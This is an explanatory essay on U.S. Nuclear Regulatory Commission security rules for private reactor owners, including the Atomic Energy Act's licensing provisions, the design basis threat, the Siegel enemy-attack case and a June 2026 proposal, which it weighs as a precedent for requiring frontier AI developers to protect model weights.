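# Nuclear Regulatory Commission security rules for private reactor owners as a precedent for regulating AI developers

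## How a private company comes under nuclear security law

In the United States, private companies own most nuclear power reactors, and federal law requires those companies to guard them. The owner must keep an armed guard force, investigate the people it lets into the plant, test them for drugs and alcohol, and be able to defeat an attacker whose abilities the government defines. These duties come with the company's operating license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues and can take away. The NRC, a federal agency with five commissioners, has licensed and inspected civilian nuclear facilities since 1975. A company that holds an NRC license is called a licensee.

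The better-known way for the government to impose security rules on a private company is by contract. A defense contractor accepts the rules in return for government work, and its staff apply for security clearances. Reactor owners sell electricity to the public, and most of their employees hold no clearance. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also sell mainly to the public and to other businesses, so the reactor rules are a possible precedent for regulating them.

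### From government monopoly to private ownership

At first no private company could own a reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed as the Cold War was beginning, left no room for commercial use of nuclear technology. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the NRC's history staff, calls the result "a virtual Government monopoly". Congress gave control to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) attributes this degree of control to security concerns and the destructive power of nuclear weapons.

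Cold War worries then pushed policy the other way. By 1953 American officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift toward it. That year, private firms told Congress that they could make little progress while the 1946 Act kept the technical data secret.

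Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 with a new act in 1954, which ended the government's monopoly on technical data and made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. Companies could now own reactors, but only under a federal license. They could not own the fuel, which the government lent to them, until Congress changed the rule in 1964.

The 1954 Act also gave the AEC the conflicting jobs of continuing the weapons program, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Willard Libby, another commissioner, worried in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and Walker and Wellock describe his view as common among AEC officials. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie.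 The AEC granted the construction permit despite the reservations of its own committee of outside safety experts. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator by giving priority to weapons and promotion.

Congress eventually split the AEC's jobs between two agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and both agencies opened on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025) in *Atomic Fission*. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power. The NRC received all of the AEC's licensing functions, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Introduction* to its own regulations. The NRC therefore still regulates reactor owners with the powers that Congress gave the AEC in 1954.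 It does not regulate the government's own defense nuclear facilities.

### The provisions that carry the regime

Lawyers usually cite the Atomic Energy Act by its original section numbers, although the text is now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. A few of its provisions largely determine how a private company comes under nuclear security law.

Section 101 makes it unlawful for anyone in the United States to make, acquire, possess or use a "utilization or production facility" without a license from the Commission (U.S. Code, *Atomic Energy Licenses*, 2015). A power reactor is a utilization facility. Because the ban covers possession as well as operation, a company that builds a reactor needs a license even if it never turns it on.

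Section 103 lets the Commission issue commercial licenses, subject to conditions it sets by rule. The applicant must be equipped to meet the Commission's safety standards, and must agree to meet them and to hand over technical information that the Commission needs to protect the public or the common defense. A license lasts up to forty years and can be renewed. The Commission must refuse a license if it believes the license would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Congress also banned foreign-owned licensees outright, but loosened the ban in 2024. The amendment, printed with the U.S. Code's *Commercial licenses*, lets the Commission license owners from India or from countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, if it finds no danger to security or public health. Countries under certain US sanctions remain excluded.

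Some of the oldest plants hold their licenses under section 104 instead, because the AEC first licensed them as demonstration projects. Congress told the Commission to regulate those plants only as much as it must to meet its obligations. The provisions below on rules, license contents, revocation and penalties apply to both kinds of license.

Section 161 gives the Commission the power to decide what a licensee must do. The Commission may set standards "by rule, regulation, or order" for the possession and use of nuclear materials, according to the U.S. Code's *General duties of Commission*. A rule goes through public notice and comment and binds everyone it describes. An order binds the licensees it names, and the NRC can issue one without writing a rule first. Either way, the standards need only be ones that the Commission considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health and safety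 and reduce danger to life or property, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation*. The 1954 law could later support rules on cybersecurity in large part because Congress did not list the threats or specify the defenses.

Section 182 requires a license applicant to give the Commission, under oath, the information it needs to judge the applicant's technical and financial qualifications, character and citizenship. An applicant that wants to operate a reactor must also supply technical specifications, which become part of the license. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* ties this information to a finding that the Commission must make, namely that the plant is consistent with the nation's defense and security and gives the public's health and safety "adequate protection". Adequate protection is the regime's minimum standard, and the NRC must ensure it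 regardless of the cost to the licensee.

The Supreme Court ruled on what the standard requires in 1961, after labor unions challenged the construction permit for the Detroit Edison project. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, the justices upheld the AEC's step-by-step procedure, under which a company first gets a construction permit and later asks for permission to operate. They also held that the Commission must make a positive finding of adequate protection before the plant operates. A lack of evidence that the plant is dangerous is not enough. The company has to give the Commission grounds for the finding before it can earn anything from the plant.

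Sections 186 and 187 give the Commission power over a license after it has issued one. Under section 186 it may revoke a license for a false statement in the application, for failure to operate the plant as the license requires, for breaking any Commission regulation, or because it learns of conditions that would have led it to refuse the license. After revocation it can take back the nuclear material at once. In cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, it can enter the plant and run it before the usual legal procedures, paying just compensation for the use. Section 187 matters more from day to day. It makes the terms of every license subject to change whenever Congress amends the Act or the Commission issues new rules, so a company licensed in 1975 cannot claim that its security duties were fixed that year. Licensees have some protection against arbitrary treatment. Section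 189 lets anyone whose interest a licensing proceeding may affect request a hearing, and licensees can challenge decisions in court.

Taking away a license shuts down a power plant, and a regulator will rarely want to go that far over a broken camera or an untrained guard. Section 234, which Congress added in 1969, allows the NRC to fine a company for violating a rule, an order or any term of its license. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The original ceiling was $5,000 per violation and $25,000 in any thirty days. In 1980 Congress raised it to $100,000 per violation and removed the monthly cap. The U.S. Code still lists that figure, but a separate law adjusts it for inflation. The maximum is now $372,240 per violation per day, so a violation that lasts thirty days could cost a company about $11.2 million. The maximum did not change this year because a government shutdown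 left officials without the October 2025 price data they needed to update it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The NRC can reduce or cancel a fine, and the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction.

### From the statute to the guard post

The guard force is a good example of how the law turns these general powers into the specific instructions that a guard at a plant gate needs.

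Congress left the size of a guard force to the Commission, which used its power under section 161 of the Act to issue Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 73 covers the physical protection of nuclear plants and materials, including guards, barriers, control of entry and cybersecurity. Its requirements are based on the design basis threat, the government's description of the attacker a licensee must be able to defeat. For a power reactor, the main concern is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against the plant that could endanger the public through radiation.

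Part 73 requires a plant to have at least ten security personnel on duty. Critics have called that minimum too low, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The industry responded that the 65 plant sites then operating employed more than 5,000 security officers, an average of about 75 per site across all shifts. Most of a plant's security needs depend on its layout, so the regulation has each company design its own defense and document it in a physical security plan, a contingency plan for responding to an attack, and a plan for training and qualifying guards. Since 2009 the NRC has also required a cybersecurity plan.

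The company submits its security plans to the NRC, and once the NRC approves them they bind the company as a condition of its license. 10 CFR 50.54 bars the company from weakening the plans unless the NRC agrees first. If a plan calls for fifteen armed officers on every shift and an NRC inspector finds twelve, the company has broken its license and can be fined under section 234, even though twelve is above the regulatory minimum. Inspectors also watch mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years, which can show that a plan does not work even when the company follows it.

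In urgent cases, the NRC can impose requirements by order before it completes a rulemaking. It did so in April 2003 to strengthen the design basis threat, and it wrote the change into its regulations four years later.

Each step in this process depends on the one before it, and the NRC controls most of them. If the NRC describes a weak attacker, the security plans will be weak too, and a company can comply fully with a plan that leaves the plant exposed. The statute does not fix this weakness. Section 161 is worded loosely enough that the Commission can also remove requirements it finds unnecessary. In June 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen many of its security and drug-testing rules under a presidential order to reduce regulatory burdens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) estimates that the changes would save industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, and maintains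 that security would remain adequate.

### Licenses and facility clearances

The NRC also runs a system much more like defense contracting. Part 95 of its regulations covers facility clearances, which are government approvals for a company to hold classified information. It applies only to licensees that need access to such information, and it follows the National Industrial Security Program, which also covers defense contractors. The June 2026 proposal would bring the two closer by replacing duplicate NRC requirements with references to the contractors' manual.

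A company normally gets a facility clearance because a government agency wants it to do classified work, and its duties largely end if it gives up the work and returns the information. A reactor owner's security duties come with the reactor license. They apply even if the owner never sees classified information, and it cannot avoid them by turning down government business. Because these duties don't depend on access to classified information, most guards at a reactor can read the security plan they carry out without holding a clearance. The law protects the sensitive parts of the plan as Safeguards Information, an unclassified category open to people whom the company has vetted and who need it.

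This distinction has exceptions. Fuel plants that handle weapons-usable material, such as the highly enriched uranium in Navy reactor fuel, hold facility clearances as well as NRC licenses, and their workers need government clearance to get near the material. Some reactor companies also have a few employees with clearances so that the government can brief them on classified threats. These companies would have the same duty to defend their plants without the clearances.

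Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are closer to reactor owners here than to defense contractors. Their most valuable asset is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever copies the weights can run the model. Some of these companies also work for defense agencies, but they generally train their models with private money for commercial customers, and no classified contract covers the weights. A facility clearance would protect the government's secrets at such a company but not the weights. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic present the 1954 Act as a model for AI, mainly because it put commercial growth under a single federal regulator. For security, the more useful feature of the Act is that it lets the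 government impose protective duties on a private company that has no classified work.

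## The design basis threat: defining the attacker a reactor owner must defeat

Every reactor's security plan must work against a particular attacker, which 10 CFR 73.1 describes in about a page of public text. The current wording comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a rule that took effect that April.

The regulation contains two design basis threats. Owners of power reactors must defend against radiological sabotage. A handful of fuel plants hold enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to interest someone building a bomb, and their operators must defend against both sabotage and theft of that material.

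Reactor owners don't have to plan for the theft threat because their fuel is very hard to steal. Spent fuel is bulky, hot and dangerously radioactive. In 2005, Duke Energy wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba plant, which technically made the theft threat apply. NRC staff exempted the company from several of the theft requirements for the same reason, since each assembly was over twelve feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than six percent plutonium.

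AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, because a thief can copy a model's weights onto a drive or send them over a network while the developer still has the original. The theft threat for fuel plants may therefore be a closer model for AI than the sabotage threat for reactors, although reactors get most of the attention.

### The attacker's abilities

The NRC now defines the two threats in almost the same words. In both, the attackers may use open violence, stealth or deception. They are well trained, perhaps by a military, and willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to pick out the equipment they need to destroy. They carry automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they can arrive by land or water. Someone inside the plant may help them, either by passing on information or by opening doors, disabling alarms and joining the fight.

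The owner must also defend against an insider, a bomb in a land vehicle or boat, and a cyberattack. Attackers may time the bomb to go off during a ground assault. The NRC describes a cyberattack as exploiting weaknesses in the plant's computers to change or destroy data and code, lock people out of systems, or stop the equipment the computers control.

The 2007 rule changed the sabotage threat as follows.

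| Attribute | Before 2007 | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking force | "Several persons" | One group, several groups, groups plus individuals, or separate individuals |
| Commitment and knowledge | Well trained and dedicated | Also willing to kill or be killed, and able to identify key equipment |
| Inside help | A knowledgeable individual | Knowledgeable help, with no number |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
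| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | In a four-wheel-drive land vehicle | In any land vehicle or a boat, possibly alongside an assault |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Present |

Some of these small edits removed limits on the attacker an owner must plan for. Under the old wording, an owner could argue that the rule did not cover a second insider or a weapon heavier than an automatic rifle. The new wording lets the NRC assume a stronger attacker without amending the regulation.

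The NRC first proposed to describe attackers operating as "one or more teams". Commenters objected to the "or", citing a 2005 licensing decision in the Catawba case that had found this kind of phrase ambiguous. They warned that a company might prepare for one team and ignore the possibility of three. The Commission did not concede the point, but it replaced the phrase with the four modes of attack in the table, and a plan that can defeat only one of them does not comply.

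### What the public text leaves out

The NRC sets out the number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons in "adversary characteristics documents" and in guides that explain how to comply, not in the regulation itself.

The details of the design basis threat that reactor owners work from are Safeguards Information, which requires no clearance. The 2007 rule lists a separate guide for each threat. Regulatory Guide 5.69, on sabotage, is the one reactor owners use, and it contains Safeguards Information. Regulatory Guide 5.70, on theft, contains classified information. NRC guidance treats the details as Safeguards Information, while the Congressional Research Service calls them classified, which is correct for the theft guide and for some of the intelligence behind both threats. The status of the adversary characteristics documents is less clear, because the NRC describes them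 only as containing "classified or" Safeguards Information.

Only the text of 73.1 is legally binding. The guides and the adversary documents describe ways to comply. The NRC can change them after one of its regular threat reviews without asking for public comment, as long as the new details fit within the rule's public text.

Several citizen groups called this secret rulemaking and objected that the NRC had shown drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, before the comment period closed. The NRC replied that the institute had the necessary clearance and needed the drafts to help companies plan their defenses. The agency said it had also shared them with New Jersey and Illinois on the same terms, and that members of the public had managed to comment on attacker numbers and bomb sizes without seeing the documents. Industry also objected, because it wanted the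 documents written into the rule so that companies would have a say whenever the details changed.

I would not dismiss either complaint, since a change in the guides can in practice mean more guards or thicker walls. The NRC agreed to document its reasons for future changes, but Gregory Jaczko, one of the five commissioners, thought this was not enough. In the commissioners' voting record, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007), he noted that the agency had no public criteria for deciding which abilities to assume the attacker has, and asked it to publish some.

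### From the attacker to a security plan

A companion regulation, 10 CFR 73.55, applies the design basis threat to a particular site. Its current objective is to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The owner first identifies target sets, which are groups of equipment and operator actions that an attacker would have to knock out completely to cause either outcome. The owner then designs a defense that can detect intruders, assess whether an alarm is real, delay the attackers, and intercept and stop them before they knock out an entire target set.

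The regulation also sets fixed requirements, including clear strips of ground along barriers, searches of people and vehicles, a minimum level of outdoor lighting, and at least ten armed responders.

An invented plant shows how the pieces fit together. It has two cooling pumps in separate buildings, and either pump can keep the core cool. Destroying one pump achieves nothing, so the two pumps together form a target set. Suppose that:

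- an officer needs 30 seconds to confirm on camera that a fence alarm is real;
- armed responders then need three minutes to reach their positions;
- a single group of attackers needs six minutes from the alarm to destroy both pumps.

The defenders are in place after three and a half minutes, which leaves two and a half minutes to spare.

If the attackers split into two groups, as 73.1 allows, neither group has to cross the site, so they need only four minutes. The margin shrinks to 30 seconds, and the responders have to cover two buildings at once. If an insider also saves them a minute by unlocking a door, the attackers finish before the responders arrive and the plan fails.

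The owner can fix this with measures such as stronger doors, closer guard positions or more guards. The other attributes require further defenses. A cyberattack might disable the cameras, so the plant needs a second way to check an alarm. A truck bomb can destroy a pump from outside the building, so barriers must stop vehicles far enough away for the building to survive.

The NRC lets the owner choose among these fixes. The minimum of ten responders matters only at a plant that could otherwise justify fewer.

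### Congress, the 2007 rule and the aircraft dispute

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a design basis threat in its regulations since 1979. It added protection against vehicle bombs after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. In April 2003, following the attacks of September 11, 2001, it issued an order strengthening the design basis threat.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group concerned with nuclear safety, sued over that order, arguing that the NRC had unlawfully changed its rule without rulemaking. The suit became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking. In July 2004 another citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, petitioned the NRC to raise the design basis threat to the level of the September 11 attacks, plus a margin of safety. It also wanted owners to build shields of steel beams and cables, which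 it called "beamhenges", around their plants to stop airliners.

Congress stepped in while the petition was pending. The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 added section 170E to the Atomic Energy Act, which ordered the Commission to revise the design basis threat and to consider twelve factors as it did so:

1. the events of September 11, 2001;
2. physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats;
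3. attacks by several coordinated teams with many members;
4. help from several employees;
5. suicide attacks;
6. attacks by water and air;
7. large explosives and other modern weapons;
8. attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant;
9. fires, especially long ones;
10. attacks on spent fuel shipments by large coordinated teams;
11. the adequacy of planning to protect the public around a plant;
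12. theft or diversion of nuclear material.

Congress required the Commission to consider these factors, which the Commission read as leaving it free not to adopt them. Its draft, *Design Basis Threat* (2005), mainly turned the 2003 orders into a general rule. The final version added cyberattacks, which the statute had mentioned and one commenter had requested. It also covered multiple groups, suicide attackers, insiders and boats. It left out aircraft, and it left out fires because the Commission considered a fire the result of an attack rather than an ability of the attacker.

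Some commenters objected that the rule did not require plants to defeat nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that a government terrorism report for 2001 had described four separate hijackings rather than one attack by nineteen people, although the FBI had counted them as a single act. The commission said it had set its own number, which is secret and was never meant to represent the worst case, by analyzing the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks and by studying terrorist training manuals and attacks on protected sites.

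Commissioner Edward McGaffigan defended the result in the voting record. He counted about 8,000 officers at 64 sites, or roughly 25 per shift at each site, and judged that attackers would need several times the defenders' numbers to be confident of success. He also thought a large group would probably attract police attention while it trained. But no rule required owners to keep the extra guards he was relying on.

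The Commission limited the attacker to what it thought "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against. Private guards could generally use only the weapons available to civilians, so the Commission considered it unreasonable to assume an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. Critics suspected that the limit depended on what owners could afford, which would have been unlawful under the adequate protection standard. The Commission denied this, and Jaczko also rejected cost as the test. He would have drawn the line at attackers so strong that the government would have to encourage the creation of private paramilitary forces to stop them.

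The Commission left aircraft attacks out of the threat that reactor owners must defeat. About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft supported beamhenges or similar barriers against aircraft. The Commission replied that shooting down an airliner takes missiles, which belong to the Defense Department, and that a private company would have trouble identifying a hostile aircraft and getting permission to fire in time. It relied on airport security to prevent hijackings, and on measures it had already ordered at each plant to keep the fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. Its engineering studies, which covered only a limited number of plants, found it unlikely that an airliner would both damage the core and release enough radiation to affect public health.

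The Commission rejected missiles because firing them would require permission. That reason does not really apply to beamhenges, which are steel barriers, so the Commission had to reject them on the claim that its existing measures were sufficient.

Four commissioners approved the rule in full. Commissioner Jaczko accepted the exclusion of airliners used as weapons, because of the measures for limiting damage, but he wanted new plants designed to withstand a crash. He voted against two other parts of the rule because he wanted it to mention several vehicle bombs at once, which attackers had used overseas, and to allow for an assault force arriving by air.

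Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court, and New York State joined them. They argued in their brief that the abilities of private guards should play no part in determining the scope of the threat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied their petition in July 2009, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The court wrote that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection" and that owners do not have to guard against every possible attack, Courthouse News reported. Senior Judge Hall wrote the opinion (*Public Citizen; San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*), and Judge Thomas dissented in part.

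The ruling leaves the Commission a great deal of discretion. Although Congress had specifically told it to consider attacks from the air, the Commission could still leave them out after explaining why. A legislature that wants a regulator to cover a particular attacker would do better to require that coverage outright.

Federal guards are the obvious alternative if private guards cannot stop an attack. The NRC studied and rejected the idea in 1976 and again in 2007. It estimated that the government would need more than 7,000 new employees, over twice the NRC's own staff, and that this might cost more than $1 billion a year. It also worried about having two chains of command in one plant, with the company responsible for the reactor and the government for the guards.

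### The June 2026 proposal

The next major revision began on May 23, 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(g), which covers reactor security, directs the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

The NRC announced its response on June 23, 2026. The proposal, "Modernizing Security Requirements", covers physical security, drug testing and working hours, spent fuel storage, and the handling of classified information. It keeps the sabotage threat in 73.1 as the standard for reactors. The biggest changes concern what the attacker must be prevented from doing and who must prevent it.

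At present, owners must prevent significant core damage. Under the proposal, they could choose instead to prevent a release of radiation above the dose limits the NRC uses to judge reactor designs. The main limit is 25 rem over two hours to a person at the edge of the site, five times what a nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. The NRC wants an objective that also fits new reactors without a conventional core. Owners of existing reactors could comply by continuing to prevent core damage.

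An owner that chose the dose objective would look for "achievable target sets". A target set is achievable if the attacker in 73.1 can destroy it, its loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the dose limits, and the plant's staff could not prevent that release once the attacker can no longer interfere.

In the invented plant, the two cooling pumps are currently a target set. Suppose the water around the core would last eight hours after both pumps failed, and staff could connect a portable pump within two hours of regaining control of the site. If police could end the attack within six hours, the two pumps might no longer count as an achievable target set. The owner would still have to show that the attackers could not destroy the portable pump as well.

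The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would then sort plants into three groups. A plant with achievable target sets would have to meet all of 73.55. A plant that avoids them only through active measures, such as the portable pump, could limit its security program to making sure those measures work. A plant that has no achievable target sets even without active measures would be exempt from the rest of 73.55, including the requirement for armed guards. It would still need cybersecurity and have to follow the rules on vetting and drug testing, sometimes in a lighter form.

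The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders. Each owner would work out how many it needs, and the NRC would check the answer. An owner could rely on local police or other outside responders, but would need the Commission's advance approval to rely on them entirely. The proposal would drop the requirements for a fixed lighting level and clear strips along barriers, on the ground that modern sensors have made them less necessary. Some storage sites for spent fuel would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat at all.

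Much of this is already law for reactors licensed under the NRC's new route for advanced reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), published in March, lets their owners choose the dose objective and rely on police. An owner that does so must delay the attackers long enough for the police to arrive and stop them, offer the police regular training, and have a backup for times when the police are unavailable. The June proposal would extend similar options to the older licensing routes, which cover the existing reactors.

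Including the NRC's own small savings, the estimated savings total $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. Annualized at the same rates, that is $45 million to $52 million a year, or less than $1 million for each of the country's fifty-odd plant sites. The NRC therefore probably does not expect most existing plants to cut their guard forces deeply, although it may not have counted cuts that owners are free to make later.

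The agency's main argument is that its rules are out of date. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the rules reflected past threats and technologies. Most existing plants were designed with little thought for security and had to add guards and fences later. A new reactor might sit behind barriers that an attacker could not get through in time, and a fixed number of guards would then add cost without much more protection. In a supportive comment for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, McGuire calls the proposed framework flexible and responsible.

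The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of reactor security, strongly disagrees. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the group's director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, argues that the rule's purpose is to let owners save money on security. He objects that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that caused severe damage and released more radioactive material than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He also thinks the police are a poor substitute for the plants' own guards, since they have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training and equipment to fight modern terrorists. He adds that the NRC recently abolished the security office it created after September 11.

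Lyman's comparison with Three Mile Island seems fair. About half of that reactor's core melted, but the containment building held, and no one outside the site could have received as much as 0.1 rem. A limit of 25 rem would allow a far higher dose. According to a footnote in the NRC's regulations, 25 rem is a reference value for evaluating designs, not an acceptable dose to the public in an accident. The NRC correctly replied that existing plants would comply by preventing core damage, but those plants could also switch to the weaker objective.

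Whether his objection to the police holds depends on the plant. In the invented example, the plant's own responders were in place after three and a half minutes. If the police took twenty minutes, the barriers would have to hold for more than twenty instead of six. A small reactor built underground might manage that, but most existing plants would probably struggle.

The police option also weakens the reasoning behind the 2007 rule. The Commission capped the attacker's strength at what private guards could handle, partly because of the weapons the law allowed them. If public forces may defend the reactor, it is harder to see why the limits of private guards should still set the cap.

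Lyman does praise one part of the proposal, which would strengthen protection against theft of uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Many planned small reactors would use this fuel, which the NRC now considers more dangerous than it previously assumed.

The comment period closed on July 27, 2026. As of August 7, the proposal had not become a final rule, and the Code of Federal Regulations still limited the new options to reactors on the advanced licensing route. Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC until November 23, 2026, to finish the rule.

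## Attacks by foreign states: what reactor owners need not defend against

The design basis threat includes only attackers that the Commission thinks private guards can handle. Under an older rule, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967), a company applying for a reactor license does not have to provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government "or other person". Applicants also do not have to plan for the effects of American weapons that the military uses or deploys. A nearly identical provision for newer types of license, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, extends the exemption to companies that only want approval for a site or a reactor design.

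The rule exempts owners only from measures taken "for the specific purpose" of protecting against an enemy attack. The NRC can still require a massive containment building because of accidents. That building may also help against a bomb, but the owner doesn't have to make it stronger for that reason.

### Turkey Point and the Cuban bombers

The rule grew out of a dispute over two reactors that Florida Power & Light applied to build in early 1966 at Turkey Point, on Biscayne Bay about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1968), he pointed to Cuba's proximity, its Communist government and the "instability of its leader". He argued that the relevant risk was an attack between 1970 and 2011, when the company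 expected to run the reactors, rather than an attack in 1967.

That was a sensible way to frame the risk, since nobody can move a reactor when relations with a neighboring country get worse.

The licensing board let Siegel intervene, then asked the AEC whether it should consider enemy attack at all. Six days later, in February 1967, the AEC told the board not to. It said it had never required special protection against enemy attack and had just approved a proposed rule that would not require it. When Siegel tried to cross-examine witnesses about enemy attack, the board stopped him. It then approved the construction permits and said it was making no judgment about enemy action. The AEC upheld the permits in August and adopted 50.13 in September.

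The AEC gave three practical reasons for its position:

- Nobody, least of all a civilian company, could accurately predict an enemy attack and design a plant to withstand it.
- The country had always looked to the military for this kind of defense, so that all citizens shared the burden.
- Much of the relevant information was classified, and airing the rest at a public hearing would be unwise.

It added that other structures vital to the economy faced the same danger, and that no one expected their owners to hold off a foreign military.

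In August 1968 the court rejected Siegel's challenges to both the permits and the rule. Judge McGowan wrote that Congress had left the AEC unusually free to decide how to meet the goals of the 1954 Act, and he found no sign that Congress had wanted enemy attack considered in licensing. He read "common defense and security" as covering narrower concerns, such as keeping nuclear material available to the military, preventing its loss or diversion, and keeping it from disloyal people. An applicant had to show that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against attacks a foreign enemy might make decades later. The court understood the AEC to have concluded that a heavier burden would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy, and it saw no conflict between that view and the Act.

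Siegel's best statutory evidence was a 1957 law that set up insurance and government compensation for reactor accidents. It excluded acts of war, but a congressional committee had expected it to cover sabotage that fell short of war. The court called this "very slender support". The law's compensation rules do not settle who must prevent an attack.

The court held in *Siegel* that the AEC was free to leave enemy attack out of licensing. It did not decide whether Congress could make private owners defend against foreign states, because Congress had not tried to. A legislature could therefore require AI developers to defend against foreign states without contradicting *Siegel*.

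### How the line moved from enemies to abilities

Several commenters on the 2007 rule pointed out that al-Qaeda seemed to fit the NRC's own earlier description of an "enemy of the United States", and asked why plants had to defend against al-Qaeda's methods but not against enemies. Industry commenters argued instead that the design basis threat had already reached the limit of private defense, and that requiring plants to defend against any stronger attacker would conflict with 50.13.

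The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected both arguments. It explained 50.13 as a rule about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The design basis threat describes a range of abilities, whatever the attackers' "identity, sponsorship, or nationality". On this reading, reactor owners must defend against a small team trained and paid by a foreign government if its numbers and weapons fit the description, but not against a terrorist group with much heavier weapons, even one with no government support.

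A test based on the number of attackers and their weapons is better than the one in 50.13, which depends on who sent them. The owner can know in advance what size of force and what weapons its plan has to defeat, but a guard watching people cut through a fence cannot tell who sent them.

A limit based on the abilities of private guards can also change as those abilities improve. The Commission wrote in 2007 that the threat that owners must defend against could grow if guards gained better means of response. Congress had already allowed the Commission in 2005 to authorize more powerful weapons for guards, but the Commission did not issue its final rule on enhanced weapons until March 2023, more than seventeen years later.

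Some commenters asked for a clear boundary between the owner's job and the government's. The Commission called a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred that owners, police and federal agencies plan together, so that a plant could draw on all of them in an emergency. The Commission expected a plant's guards to keep fighting a stronger attacker, with a "graded reduction in effectiveness". That is a fair expectation, because guards who hold out for ten minutes against a stronger force still give help more time to arrive.

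The same reasoning also appears in minor provisions. For example, the June 2026 proposal would drop disease-causing agents from the list of contraband that guards search for, because a plant's security program cannot reasonably identify them.

### The 2026 remark about non-state actors

That proposal also describes the attacker in a way that is hard to reconcile with the 2007 explanation. In a passage on Safeguards Information, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors" as one reason to relax the handling rules, along with the fact that the information is unclassified. Companies could discuss security plans over commercially available encrypted systems without NRC approval of each system, and could view the plans on networked computers under certain controls.

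The remark does not change 73.1, which still makes no distinction between state and non-state attackers. The Commission may only have meant that it has terrorists in mind when it sets the details. But it is deciding how well to protect documents from spies based on who would be likely to storm a plant, and these need not be the same people. A foreign intelligence service could steal a plant's security plan and pass it to a group small enough to fit the design basis threat, which the plant is supposed to defeat. Modern encryption may be good enough to prevent this, and the proposal does rely on federal encryption standards. That is a stronger argument for the change than the one about non-state actors.

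### Why theft by a state is a different problem

AI developers often fear that a foreign intelligence service will copy their model weights. Section 50.13 covers "attacks and destructive acts", which fits a bombing much better than a theft that damages nothing. *Siegel* also offers little support for excusing theft, because the court said Congress did want license holders to guard nuclear material against loss or diversion. And fuel plants that hold weapons-usable material must defend it against thieves with specified abilities, regardless of who employs them. Exempting AI developers from defending against foreign states altogether would therefore go further than nuclear law does for theft.

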